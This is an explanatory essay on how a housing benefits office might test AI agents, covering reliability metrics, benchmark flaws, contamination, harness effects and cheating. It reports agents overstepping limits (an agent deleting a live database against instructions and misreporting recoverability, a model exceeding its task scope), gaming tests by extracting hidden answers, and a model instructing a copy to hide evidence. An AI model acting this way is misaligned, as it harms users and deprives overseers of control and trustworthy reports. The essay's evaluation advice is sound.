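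An empty reply from a register is realistic, since real registers have gaps. A simulated applicant's replies should be more varied. She might send the right payslip after two weeks, or send February's when the agent asked for March's. A good agent would notice the wrong month and ask again rather than accept the payslip and calculate. *Doctorina MedBench* (2026), which tests medical consultations conducted through dialogue, treats drawing out undisclosed facts and escalating care as separate objectives. The office could also count separately how often the agent spotted the gap, asked the right person, waited, and used the answer.

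### Staying within authority

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. By his account, he had told the agent not to change anything without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It also told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable, and the company said it would keep development and live databases separate.

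This 2025 incident shows that a limit is weak when it exists only as an instruction, though one user's experience doesn't show how often agents break such limits. Lemkin had forbidden the deletion, but the agent still had the access to carry it out. Separating the databases removes that access. The housing office should do the same wherever it can, by giving the agent read-only access to registers and having the payment system reject anything above 400, or hold certain actions until a person approves them.

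Software limits can't prevent every error, though. An agent using only permitted tools can still grant 400 when the rules give 430, or mention a tenant's benefits application in a letter asking the landlord to confirm the rent. The office has to test for such errors.

More capable models do not necessarily behave better in this respect. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that, in internal tests, the model tended to exceed the scope of its authorised tasks without checking back, and did not always disclose accurately what it had done. *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, reporter.gr's Greek account of the Wall Street Journal's report, adds that the model sometimes tried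 to use outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

According to the same account, GPT-6.1 Astra was better than OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at completing demanding tasks without help. Anyone who judged it by what it wrote would have trusted it more than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, even though it behaved worse.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and preventing "laziness", or giving up when work becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. Perhaps a model that has learned to get past obstacles is also more likely to treat a missing permission as an obstacle, but the press accounts don't give failure rates or a cause.

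The models OpenAI does release may also act outside their scope. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released, was more likely than two older models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. When OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it gave no new release date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*. It planned to focus on the safety of later models, which it expects to be even more capable.

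The office can test for this trade-off by putting an obstacle in the agent's way. Suppose the earnings register is offline, and the test system contains a caseworker's login that the agent has no permission to use. A good agent leaves the file waiting, tries the register again later and tells a caseworker if the fault continues. An agent that uses the login fails, even if it finds the correct income. In the twin case, the register works again at the second attempt, and an agent fails if it abandoned the application before trying again.

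In all these tests, someone should compare the agent's closing note with the log of what it did. If the agent wrote that it checked the earnings register but the log contains no such query, it fails the test even when the payment is right. A caseworker who takes over a referred application will rely on that note and probably won't check the register again.

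## Measuring reliability with repeated runs

An agent that passes all these tests once may fail some of them the next day, because it doesn't always do the same thing with the same file. Running each test several times shows how often the result changes. It also distinguishes a consistent agent from an inconsistent one with the same average pass rate.

Suppose two agents each handle 80% of a set of old housing applications correctly. The first gets the same 80% right every time, while the second has an 80% chance of success on every application. A tester who runs each application once can't tell the agents apart, but five runs of each application make the difference obvious.

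| Measure | Patchy agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5: at least one of five runs succeeds | 80% | 99.97% |
| pass^5: all five runs succeed | 80% | 33% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

If p is an agent's chance of success on one task, then for that task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ

The tester calculates these for each task and then averages over the tasks. Raising the overall average to the fifth power instead would wrongly give the patchy agent 33% too. Since p is unknown, the tester has to estimate pass^k from the runs. If the agent succeeded in c of n runs, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded, or C(c, k) / C(n, k). An agent that succeeded in seven of eight runs scores 21/28, or 75%, for k = 2.

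Outcome consistency, as Rabanser and colleagues define it, is the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)²

The score is 1 for a task on which the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for one on which it succeeds half the time. Using only a few runs makes erratic agents look more consistent than they are. With five runs per task, the erratic agent's score would average about 0.49 instead of 0.36, because it would succeed all five times on some tasks by luck.

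Pass@k is a sensible measure when something can pick out the good attempt. For example, a programmer can have a model write five versions of a fix and keep one that passes the tests. Pass^k is more relevant to the housing office because it can't send an applicant five decisions and keep the right one.

But the office decides each application only once, so both agents would mishandle about 4,000 of its 20,000 applications a year. The office can send the kinds of application that the patchy agent gets wrong to caseworkers, if it can recognise them before the agent decides. It can't do this with the erratic agent, which may also give different decisions to two tenants in identical circumstances.

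The office can partly compensate for an erratic agent by running it twice before anything takes effect and referring the application if the results differ. If the runs are independent, both will be right for 64% of applications and both wrong for 4%, leaving the office about 6,400 disagreements a year to resolve. This doesn't help with a patchy agent, which makes the same mistake twice. With real agents, the runs may not be independent. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their failure rates underestimates how often both fail.

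### Where pass^k comes from

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k along with a test of customer-service agents. A language model plays a customer who wants, for instance, to change a flight. The agent talks to the customer, uses tools to look up and edit records, and must follow the company's policy. At the end, a program compares the database with the state it should be in. GPT-4o, then among the best models, succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

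*ReliabilityBench* (2026) summarises the τ-bench findings by saying that an agent with 60% success in single runs may manage only 25% across repeated ones. If the 25% refers to eight runs, as in the original test, the agent must have solved some tasks nearly every time, because an agent with a 60% chance on every task would succeed eight times in a row less than 2% of the time. METR's data showed the same pattern, with most sets of repeated runs ending in all successes or all failures.

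The original test had 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Its successor, τ²-bench, adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer also has tools, according to *MUA-RL* (2025). The agent may have to talk the customer through fixing a phone, much as the housing agent might have to tell an applicant how to download a payslip.

A leaderboard on Steel.dev lists GPT-5.2 at 69.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 62.9% on the newer tasks. Developers have released stronger models since, and the entries come from several sources with different set-ups, so small differences mean little. Claude Sonnet 4.5's figure is a pass^1 score, the average success rate in a single run, which can't distinguish an agent that consistently fails certain tasks from one that fails unpredictably. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of τ-bench, reports that the original's method of combining scores overestimates some models.

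### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University have made the most thorough measurements of reliability so far. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on the 165 tasks of GAIA and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier check had found errors in them.

Each agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, the researchers set the models' temperature (how randomly a model chooses its words) to zero. Results still varied, partly because tiny rounding differences arise when a server handles other requests at the same time. The researchers also paraphrased the instructions, made tools fail, changed the format of the data, and asked each agent how confident it was in its work.

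Readers found a mistake in how an earlier preprint of the study calculated outcome consistency. The version published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning corrects it, so consistency figures quoted from the preprint are best ignored.

The team reports 12 metrics across four dimensions of reliability, each scored from 0 to 1. The scores are on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The table below covers the oldest model in the study and two recent ones, using the tracker's pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

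| Score on the 26 airline tasks | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Robustness | 0.979 | 0.922 | 0.973 |
| Calibration | 0.329 | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | 0.411 | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Predictability (from the Brier score) | 0.380 | 0.695 | 0.844 |
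| Compliance | 0.359 | 0.949 | 0.936 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

### Consistency

GPT-5.5 is almost exactly as accurate as the two imaginary agents, and its outcome consistency of 0.829 is much closer to the patchy agent's. The table's accuracy, consistency and compliance figures all fit three runs per task, or 78 runs in total, rather than the five per task that the paper describes. Assuming three runs, the figures imply that GPT-5.5 had mixed results on five of the 26 tasks, solved 18 or 19 every time, and failed two or three every time. An erratic agent with the same average accuracy would have had mixed results on about 13.

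Claude 3 Haiku's consistency was nearly as high, but mainly because it failed 16 to 18 of the tasks every time. Outcome consistency is designed to count repeated failure the same as repeated success, so it means little without the accuracy.

GPT-5.5 was much less consistent on GAIA, where agents answer questions using the open web. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA reports an accuracy of 62.8% and an outcome consistency of only 0.60. Consistency on a structured task evidently doesn't guarantee consistency on an open-ended one. The housing office's work includes both kinds of task, since registers return fixed fields but applicants write free text.

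The team also measured whether an agent works in the same way each time. One metric compares how often it uses each type of action in different runs. Another compares the order of the actions by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run into the other. For example, an agent might check the residence, income and tenancy registers in that order in one run, then income, residence and tenancy in the next. It would score 1 on the first metric because it used the same actions, but 0.33 on the second because two of the three positions differ.

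Agents generally scored higher on the types of action they took than on the order of those actions. A change of order would be harmless in the register example, but an agent that sometimes calculates the allowance before checking the earnings register has a fault, even if the amount is correct. The office should therefore decide which steps have a required order and count only departures from that order.

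The last metric measures how consistent time and cost are across runs. For each resource, the researchers divide the standard deviation across runs by the mean. They then average these ratios and raise e to the negative of that average, so more variation gives a lower score. Scores were low on GAIA. Such variation would matter to the office's budget, but it shouldn't affect whether an applicant gets her rent money.

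Rabanser and colleagues combine these by averaging three numbers with equal weight: outcome consistency, the mean of the two action metrics, and the resource metric.

### Robustness

Applicants don't all write alike, and registers sometimes go down or change their format. The researchers measure how well an agent copes with such changes by dividing its accuracy under the changed conditions by its normal accuracy:

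R = min(accuracy under changed conditions / normal accuracy, 1)

An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. The overall robustness score is the average of three such ratios, one each for tool faults, format changes, and paraphrased instructions.

Most agents scored close to 1 when tools failed, but the test was mild. The injected faults, such as timeouts and server errors, affected 20% of tool calls. According to the pseudocode in the paper's appendix, the software that injected a fault then retried the call up to three times, with successive chances of success of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time, so an agent would have seen an error in about 2% of its calls. In a task with ten calls, about four runs in five would have no visible fault. The high scores are therefore weak evidence of how an agent would behave if the earnings register were down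 all morning.

Format changes also did little damage. In one example, a flight's departure time changed from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM", and the field names changed too. The researchers note that these changes cover only some of what agents encounter in deployment.

Paraphrases did more harm. GPT-4o rewrote each instruction in five ways that imitated real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Most of the leading models handled the paraphrases well on τ-bench, but several lost a good deal of accuracy on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's airline tasks leave few valid courses of action, so a slight misreading does limited damage, whereas on the web it can lead the agent to an entirely different search.

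For the housing office, the natural way to run this test is to reword the applicants' letters, since its instructions to the agent stay the same. It should also compare the results application by application. If rewording makes the agent get ten applications wrong that it had got right, and ten right that it had got wrong, its accuracy hasn't changed and the ratio is still 1, but 20 people would receive a different decision because of how they phrased a letter.

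### Predictability

An agent that can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong can refer them and decide the others. To test this ability, the researchers asked each agent after every task to rate its confidence that it had succeeded, from 0 to 100.

Calibration is agreement between this confidence and how often the agent is right. The researchers sort the tasks into groups by confidence and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of successes:

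calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |ȳ_b − c̄_b|

Here N is the number of tasks, n_b is the number in group b, ȳ_b is the share of those that succeeded, and c̄_b is the average confidence. Suppose the agent is 90% confident about 60 applications and gets 48 right, and 60% confident about another 40 and gets 24 right. The gap between confidence and success rate is 10 percentage points in the larger group and zero in the smaller one, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.06. The calibration score is 1 minus the error, or 0.94.

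Good calibration isn't enough. An agent that is right 80% of the time could report 80% confidence for every application and have no calibration error, but the office couldn't tell which applications to check. Discrimination measures how well the agent's confidence separates successes from failures. The researchers pair every successful task with every failed one and calculate the share of pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success. Uninformative confidence scores give about 0.5.

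The Brier score combines both qualities. If c is the agent's confidence, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, it is the average over tasks of

(c − y)²

An agent that is 90% confident in an answer gets a Brier score of 0.01 for that answer if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues use 1 minus the Brier score as their predictability score.

An agent that stated GPT-5.5's average accuracy, 79.5%, as its confidence on every task would get a predictability score of 0.837, almost the same as GPT-5.5's 0.844. GPT-5.2 scored 0.695, below the 0.761 it would have got by always stating its average accuracy. An agent with accuracy a can score 1 − a(1 − a) this way without knowing anything about individual tasks. A rise in predictability may therefore come from higher accuracy and better knowledge of that accuracy, rather than from a better ability to recognise failures.

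GPT-5.5 seems to have some of that ability, since its discrimination was 0.72. Its predictability score was held down by a calibration error of 11 points, which the office could correct. If the agent was right 80% of the time when it reported 90% confidence, the office could read 90% as 80%. This adjustment can't fix poor discrimination, because it leaves the order of the confidence scores unchanged.

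Calibration improved noticeably in newer models, especially the Claude models, but discrimination improved only on τ-bench and got worse on GAIA in some recent models. Gemini 3.5 Flash had one of the highest accuracies on GAIA, 79.2%, but a discrimination of only 0.57. Even on τ-bench, the researchers found that for most models, setting aside the least confident answers worked no better than choosing answers to set aside at random. They credit only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 with a modest ability to identify which answers to set aside. GPT-5.5's discrimination of 0.72 suggests that it may have this ability too, but that figure is based on only 16 failed runs.

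These results are much less encouraging than those of Decision2Care, the medical agent that kept about half of its cases and got 98.5% of them right. This may be partly because of how the agents produced their confidence. Decision2Care's model gave a probability to each option as it worked, while the Princeton team asked for a single number at the end. The team chose this method because most users of commercial models can't see the internal probabilities and would have to ask too. A housing office that buys a commercial model would probably be in the same position, so before letting the agent choose which applications to refer, it should test on its own old applications whether the agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

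### Safety

The Princeton team's safety measure is meant to separate harmful failures from harmless ones, which an accuracy score counts the same. GPT-4o checked the record of each run against rules written for the test. On τ-bench, the rules covered violations such as changing bookings without authority, charging or refunding wrong amounts, and failing to verify the customer's identity.

Compliance is the share of tasks without a violation. For each task that has one, the team gives its worst violation a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity. The safety score is then

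safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average weight of those violations)

GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of its 78 runs, and the violations had an average weight of 0.6, so its safety score is 1 − 0.064 × 0.6, or 0.96. An average weight above 0.5 is possible only if at least one violation got the highest rating. So although GPT-5.5 was one of the best models in the study, at least one of its runs probably contained what the office would call a serious error.

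Rabanser and colleagues calculate the overall score as the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. They leave safety out because an average hides rare disasters. If the housing agent wrongly refused 1% of applicants, each a violation of the highest severity, and never broke another rule, its safety score would be 0.99, even though 200 people a year would lose money they were entitled to. Including that score in the average would raise the overall score of almost any agent. The team therefore treats safety as a separate condition that an agent has to meet whatever its other scores are. The office could also count each named serious error separately, since the safety score still mixes frequency with severity.

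Newer models broke far fewer rules than Claude 3 Haiku, which broke at least one in about 64% of runs. GPT-5.5 showed no visible improvement over GPT-5.2, but their results differed by only one run out of 78.

The most common violation in all models was a wrong amount of money, such as a refund larger than what the customer had paid. Princeton's *Key Findings* describes it as still the most frequent failure in the newest models. This is a problem for an office whose job is to pay the right amount. The office can prevent some of these errors by having ordinary software calculate the allowance, as most benefit offices presumably do already, but the agent would still supply the figures for the calculation.

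### Does reliability follow from capability?

Over the 24 months the study covers, reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that making models more capable won't be enough to make them dependable. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less consistent, perhaps because they can approach a task in more ways.

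One objection to measuring reliability separately is that a sufficiently capable model would also be reliable. A model that is always right gives the same result every time and can correctly report 100% confidence. On this view, developers should concentrate on accuracy.

Rabanser and colleagues reply that this holds only at perfect accuracy, which current models are far from reaching on realistic tasks. Testers also keep writing harder benchmarks, so models may continue to fall short of it. Two models with the same average accuracy can behave very differently when that average is below 100%.

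Their GAIA results support the last point. One agent, with 68.5% accuracy, had a nearly perfect calibration score of 0.97 but lost 23% of its successes when the instructions were paraphrased. Another, with 73.3% accuracy, lost only 4% but had a calibration score of 0.76. Accuracy alone would not have revealed these differences. OpenAI's experience with GPT-6.1 Astra suggests the same is true of conduct, since that model was better than its predecessor at demanding tasks but worse at staying within its authority.

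But the objection is stronger than the reply suggests, because some reliability metrics must be high well before accuracy is perfect. Outcome consistency, the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, can never be lower than the same formula applied to the average success rate. An agent with 80% accuracy could have an outcome consistency as low as 0.36, but the minimum is 0.81 at 95% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%, which leaves hardly any inconsistency to measure. An agent with 99% accuracy still makes 200 errors in 20,000 applications, however, and consistency doesn't measure how serious they are. An agent that is 99% accurate on well-written instructions may also be less accurate on badly written ones.

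The finding that reliability has hardly improved also depends on how reliability is defined. The overall score on the airline tasks rose from 0.70 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.89 for GPT-5.5, and more than four-fifths of that rise came from predictability. Outcome consistency rose only from 0.76 to 0.83, because Claude 3 Haiku already got credit for failing the same tasks every time. Pass^3 improved much more. The scores imply that Claude 3 Haiku solved between one and three of the 26 tasks in all three runs, GPT-5.2 solved 12 or 13, and GPT-5.5 solved 18 or 19.

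Someone who takes reliability to mean "does the job every time" would say it has improved enormously, largely because the models became more capable. Rabanser and colleagues designed their metrics to be independent of accuracy because they want to measure what accuracy leaves out. Both definitions are reasonable, but an office that reads "reliability has barely improved" may draw the wrong conclusion if it has pass^k in mind. An office could also make the opposite mistake and choose an agent for its high reliability score. One agent had an overall reliability of 0.82, higher than GPT-5.5's 0.79, but no office should want it because its accuracy on GAIA was only 25.7%.

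### How far to trust the scores

An agent's rank can depend heavily on which of the study's two benchmarks is used. GPT-5.5 ranked second of the 15 agents on τ-bench and eighth on GAIA. With only 26 airline tasks, one or two odd results can also change a score noticeably. The number of tasks and runs needed depends on the error rate the office is willing to accept.

Rabanser and colleagues used one harness for each benchmark, and they acknowledge that a different harness could give quite different results. For example, a harness that makes the agent follow a fixed order of steps would probably make it more consistent. The study's temperature setting may also have made some agents look more consistent than they would be in use, because developers sometimes choose a higher temperature to improve accuracy.

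The safety scores rely on GPT-4o's judgement, and GPT-4o is older and weaker than many of the models it judged. If it missed a violation, the agent's safety score went up. The researchers list human checks as future work. The office could have a caseworker read every test run in which the agent refused an application or changed a payment, since a few hundred runs would contain a manageable number of these.

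The weights are a matter of choice, as the team also says. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and an agent with 34.4% accuracy both have an overall reliability of 0.79. Counting predictability twice would put GPT-5.5 ahead, while counting consistency twice would favor the other agent. Neither weighting is more correct in general. A designer who wants an agent to suggest varied ideas may not want consistency at all, but a benefits office should make the same decision for two tenants with the same facts. The office would therefore do better to set a minimum for each metric it cares about than to combine the metrics into one score.

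## Checking that the test itself is sound

Every measure of an agent, from average success to pass^k, depends on the test marking each run correctly, and many tests don't. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applies a three-part checklist to ten popular agent benchmarks. The first part, task validity, requires that an agent can succeed at a task if and only if it has the ability the test is meant to measure. The second, outcome validity, requires that the scoring counts a run as a success if and only if the agent completed the task. The third covers whether the developers report what a reader needs to interpret the scores. Seven of the ten benchmarks had faults in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten in reporting.

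In 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The right response is to leave the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing also passes. Such an agent scored 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%.

The housing office could easily make the same mistake. If an applicant should be refused and the agent crashes when it opens her file, she gets no payment, so the agent would pass under a simple answer key. To find such faults, the office can run dummy agents through its test before the real one. One might do nothing, another refer every application and a third grant them all. If any of them scores well, the scoring is too generous. Zhu and colleagues also recommend an automatic solver that carries out a correct solution. The office could replay an experienced caseworker's steps, and if that run fails,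 either the task is impossible or the scoring is wrong.

### Wrong answer keys

When several strong agents fail the same task in the same way, the answer key may be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, in which Cuadron and other researchers had found faults such as incorrect answers and ambiguous instructions. Agents' accuracy was significantly higher on the remaining 26 tasks than on the full set, and most agents' calibration improved too. An agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if its solution is marked wrong.

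Careful checking does not always prevent this. SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repair, contains 500 problems that OpenAI selected in 2024 after three experts reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each of these problems, and serious flaws were found in 59.4% of them.

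In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct repairs. One test loaded a function by a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a repair failed unless it happened to use that name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the description didn't include. A housing test could similarly fail an agent for checking the registers in an unusual but harmless order, or for not updating a child-benefit record that the original caseworker happened to correct on the same day.

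The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a model often failed them. The flawed problems it found number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. Because of this selection, the audit was also unlikely to find tests that are too lenient, since models pass those. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents passed 5.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified without a correct repair. An office that rereads only its agent's failures will correct the errors that lower the score and miss those that raise it, so it should also reread a random sample of the successes.

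A key needs to be much more accurate than the agent it is used to judge. Suppose the agent has to choose between granting and refusing, and gets a share a of decisions right, while a share e of the answers in the key are wrong. If the two kinds of error are independent, the measured score is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If an agent gets 99% of yes-or-no decisions right and the answer key has an independent 5% error rate, the agent scores 94.1%, and most of its apparent errors are errors in the key. When the two sets of errors are related, the score could be too high. An agent that learned from the office's old decisions might repeat a caseworker's misreading of a rule and be marked correct because the key contains the same mistake.

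### Tasks seen in training

A model that has seen a task and its solution in training may remember the solution instead of working it out, a problem testers call contamination. One possible sign is that the model uses details the task didn't give it.

In one SWE-bench Verified problem, the hidden tests required a setting with a specific name that the problem description did not explicitly give. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the name from the software's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 probe three models for memorized details, with 15 turns allowed per problem. All three reproduced details of some problems. Given only a problem's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced its description and the exact fix.

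OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful gains in real software work, and stopped reporting scores on it. The evidence for contamination is strong, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points contamination added to the scores. The contamination probably affects other research, since both PACE and *APTBench* used scores on this benchmark to measure how good an agent is.

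The housing office's old files should be fairly safe from contamination because they aren't public. The office should still avoid well-known appeal cases, whose facts and results may be on the web. The agent is supposed to know the housing rules, so having learned them in training isn't contamination.

The office itself is more likely to spoil the test. If staff rewrite the agent's instructions every time it fails a test application, the score will rise partly because the instructions now fit those applications. Staff should use one set of applications to revise the instructions, then measure the result on another set that neither they nor the supplier has used.

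### Dependence on the harness

A score reflects both the model and the harness it runs in, and the same model can do far better or worse in another harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which an agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model's best scores were 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

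In the Standard harness, which is the same for all developers' models, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The model scored 62.7% in the Standard harness at the highest reasoning setting and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness at a lower one. The difference in settings does not explain the gap, because the model still scored 98.6% in the Provider Adapter harness at the highest setting. With reasoning switched off, it scored 96.7% there and 35.2% in the Standard harness.

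OpenAI had noticed the effect with an earlier model. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI was testing its own model and had an interest in scoring higher, but ARC Prize's later results support its explanation.

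People can easily compare scores from different harnesses by accident. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though Sol had used the Standard harness and Astra had used a different one. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, so the improvement was still very large.

ARC Prize considers both harnesses legitimate because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, and the other measures what a model can do with its developer's own features. The housing office instead needs to know how well the agent it intends to deploy will do, so it has to test that agent in its own harness, with the same instructions, tools, permissions and memory it will have in deployment.

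The agent's memory needs its own test. When the agent asks an applicant for a payslip, the reply may take three weeks. If the harness saves the letters but not the agent's reason for asking, the agent may accept the wrong month's payslip or ask for the same one again. A test that supplies every reply immediately would miss this fault, so the testers should close the agent's session after each request and start a new one when the reply arrives.

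### Cheating

An agent can also raise its score by exploiting the test. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In June it reported that it had detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated in the same type of harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it planted code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

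METR's estimate of the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

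METR doesn't consider any of the three measurements robust. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success treats finding the answer as the same as doing the work. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

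An office deciding whether to let an agent act alone should count cheating as failure, because the agent's not solving the case honestly matters more than whether it could have. The office should also record the attempt to cheat separately, as evidence about the agent's conduct.

Cheating and accidental shortcuts tend to leave odd patterns in the results, so Zhu and colleagues advise testers to inspect outliers. In practice runs on CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, agents succeeded every time at one kind of attack because they could reach the target server directly from the same network, without carrying out the attack. Closing that route lowered success rates by 10%.

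An agent tested on last year's applications could look in the payments register, find what the office paid the applicant, and enter the same amount without reading the lease. It might do this without intending to cheat, since caseworkers often look at earlier payments. The office therefore has to restore the file and every register to their state on the day the application arrived, and keep the answer key where the agent can't access it. On SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance programming, the scoring tests were in a password-protected archive, but Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could overwrite them without the password. It could then score 100% without completing any tasks.

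*Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a science benchmark that takes several of these precautions. The agent under test can't reach the test data, and a separate agent calculates the score with standard code. Another agent reads every trajectory for signs of cheating, and the researchers checked its judgements against people's. The housing office could use similar software to flag suspicious runs, and have a caseworker read those and some of the others.

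### Models that recognise a test

An agent that recognises a test might act more carefully than it would in real use. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol had considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment, but did not report that the model behaved differently as a result.

METR found the model's open misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. That worry has some basis, since the incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to hide evidence. METR adds that tests before release can't show whether a model has learned to avoid detection unless the testers have deep access to the developer's internal systems.

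The housing office won't have that access, but it can remove obvious signs of a test, such as an applicant called "Test Person", an empty inbox or a register of only 50 people. It could also run the same applications with and without these clues. If the agent checks more registers or refers more cases when the clues are there, its ordinary test results are probably too favourable. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that the results are reliable, because the agent might have recognised both versions as tests. This is another reason to enforce limits in software, since those limits work whether or not the agent detects a test.

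### Resemblance to the job

A test can be free of all these faults and still measure the wrong work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones, including that no other agents take part and that few tasks involve scarce resources or penalties for mistakes. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the results about whether AI will replace office workers. That seems too strong, since models that complete ever longer tasks of the same kind have clearly improved at something. But the differences matter to an office where a tenant can lose her flat because of a mistake.

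Rystrøm and colleagues derived criteria for public-sector benchmarks from research on public administration and automation, and their survey found no benchmark that met them all. By these criteria, the tasks should be realistic and connected, occur in about the same proportions as in real work, and come from public bodies or from work under the same requirements. The benchmark should also report success, cost and fairness.

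The researchers identified 518 agent benchmarks in their survey. Of these, 308 were realistic. Of the realistic ones, 94 were built around a process, and eight of those concerned the public sector. None of the eight reported both cost and fairness. They dealt with courts, climate finance, logistics and security, so none covered benefit applications.

A language model did most of the classification, so the intermediate counts are uncertain. In a sample that the researchers labelled themselves, the model classified 27% of papers as process-based, compared with the researchers' 9%, so the count of 94 may be too high. The model also applied a narrower definition of the public sector and may have missed some benchmarks there. The count of zero is more reliable, because only one of the 518 reported both cost and fairness, and the model's labels matched the researchers' well on those two criteria.

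According to Rystrøm and colleagues, a benchmark is more informative the more of the criteria it meets. By that standard, τ-bench is of some use to the housing office, since the agents it tests also follow a policy and change records. It can help the office decide which agents to try, but the office has to provide the test of its own applications.

### A test set for the housing office

The office should sort its past applications by type and draw a random sample from each type. If staff choose the applications themselves, they will probably pick tidy or memorable ones. The sample should include applications that people abandoned, because an applicant who never sent a missing payslip may have received a confusing request.

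Rare types need a larger share of the test than they have of the workload, or there will be too few to learn from. The office then has to weight the results back to the real proportions. The figures below are invented.

| Type of application | Share of a year's applications | Share of the test | Handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee, complete papers | 70% | 40% | 97% |
| Employee, missing or conflicting papers | 27% | 40% | 88% |
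| Self-employed | 3% | 20% | 65% |

The plain average over the test is 87%. Weighted by the first column of figures, the average is 0.70 × 97 + 0.27 × 88 + 0.03 × 65, or 93.6%, which is a better estimate of how the agent would do over a year. But the weighted average almost hides the agent's poor results on applications from the self-employed, where it would mishandle about 210 of 600. The office should therefore report results separately for each type of application, and also for each language in which applicants write their letters.

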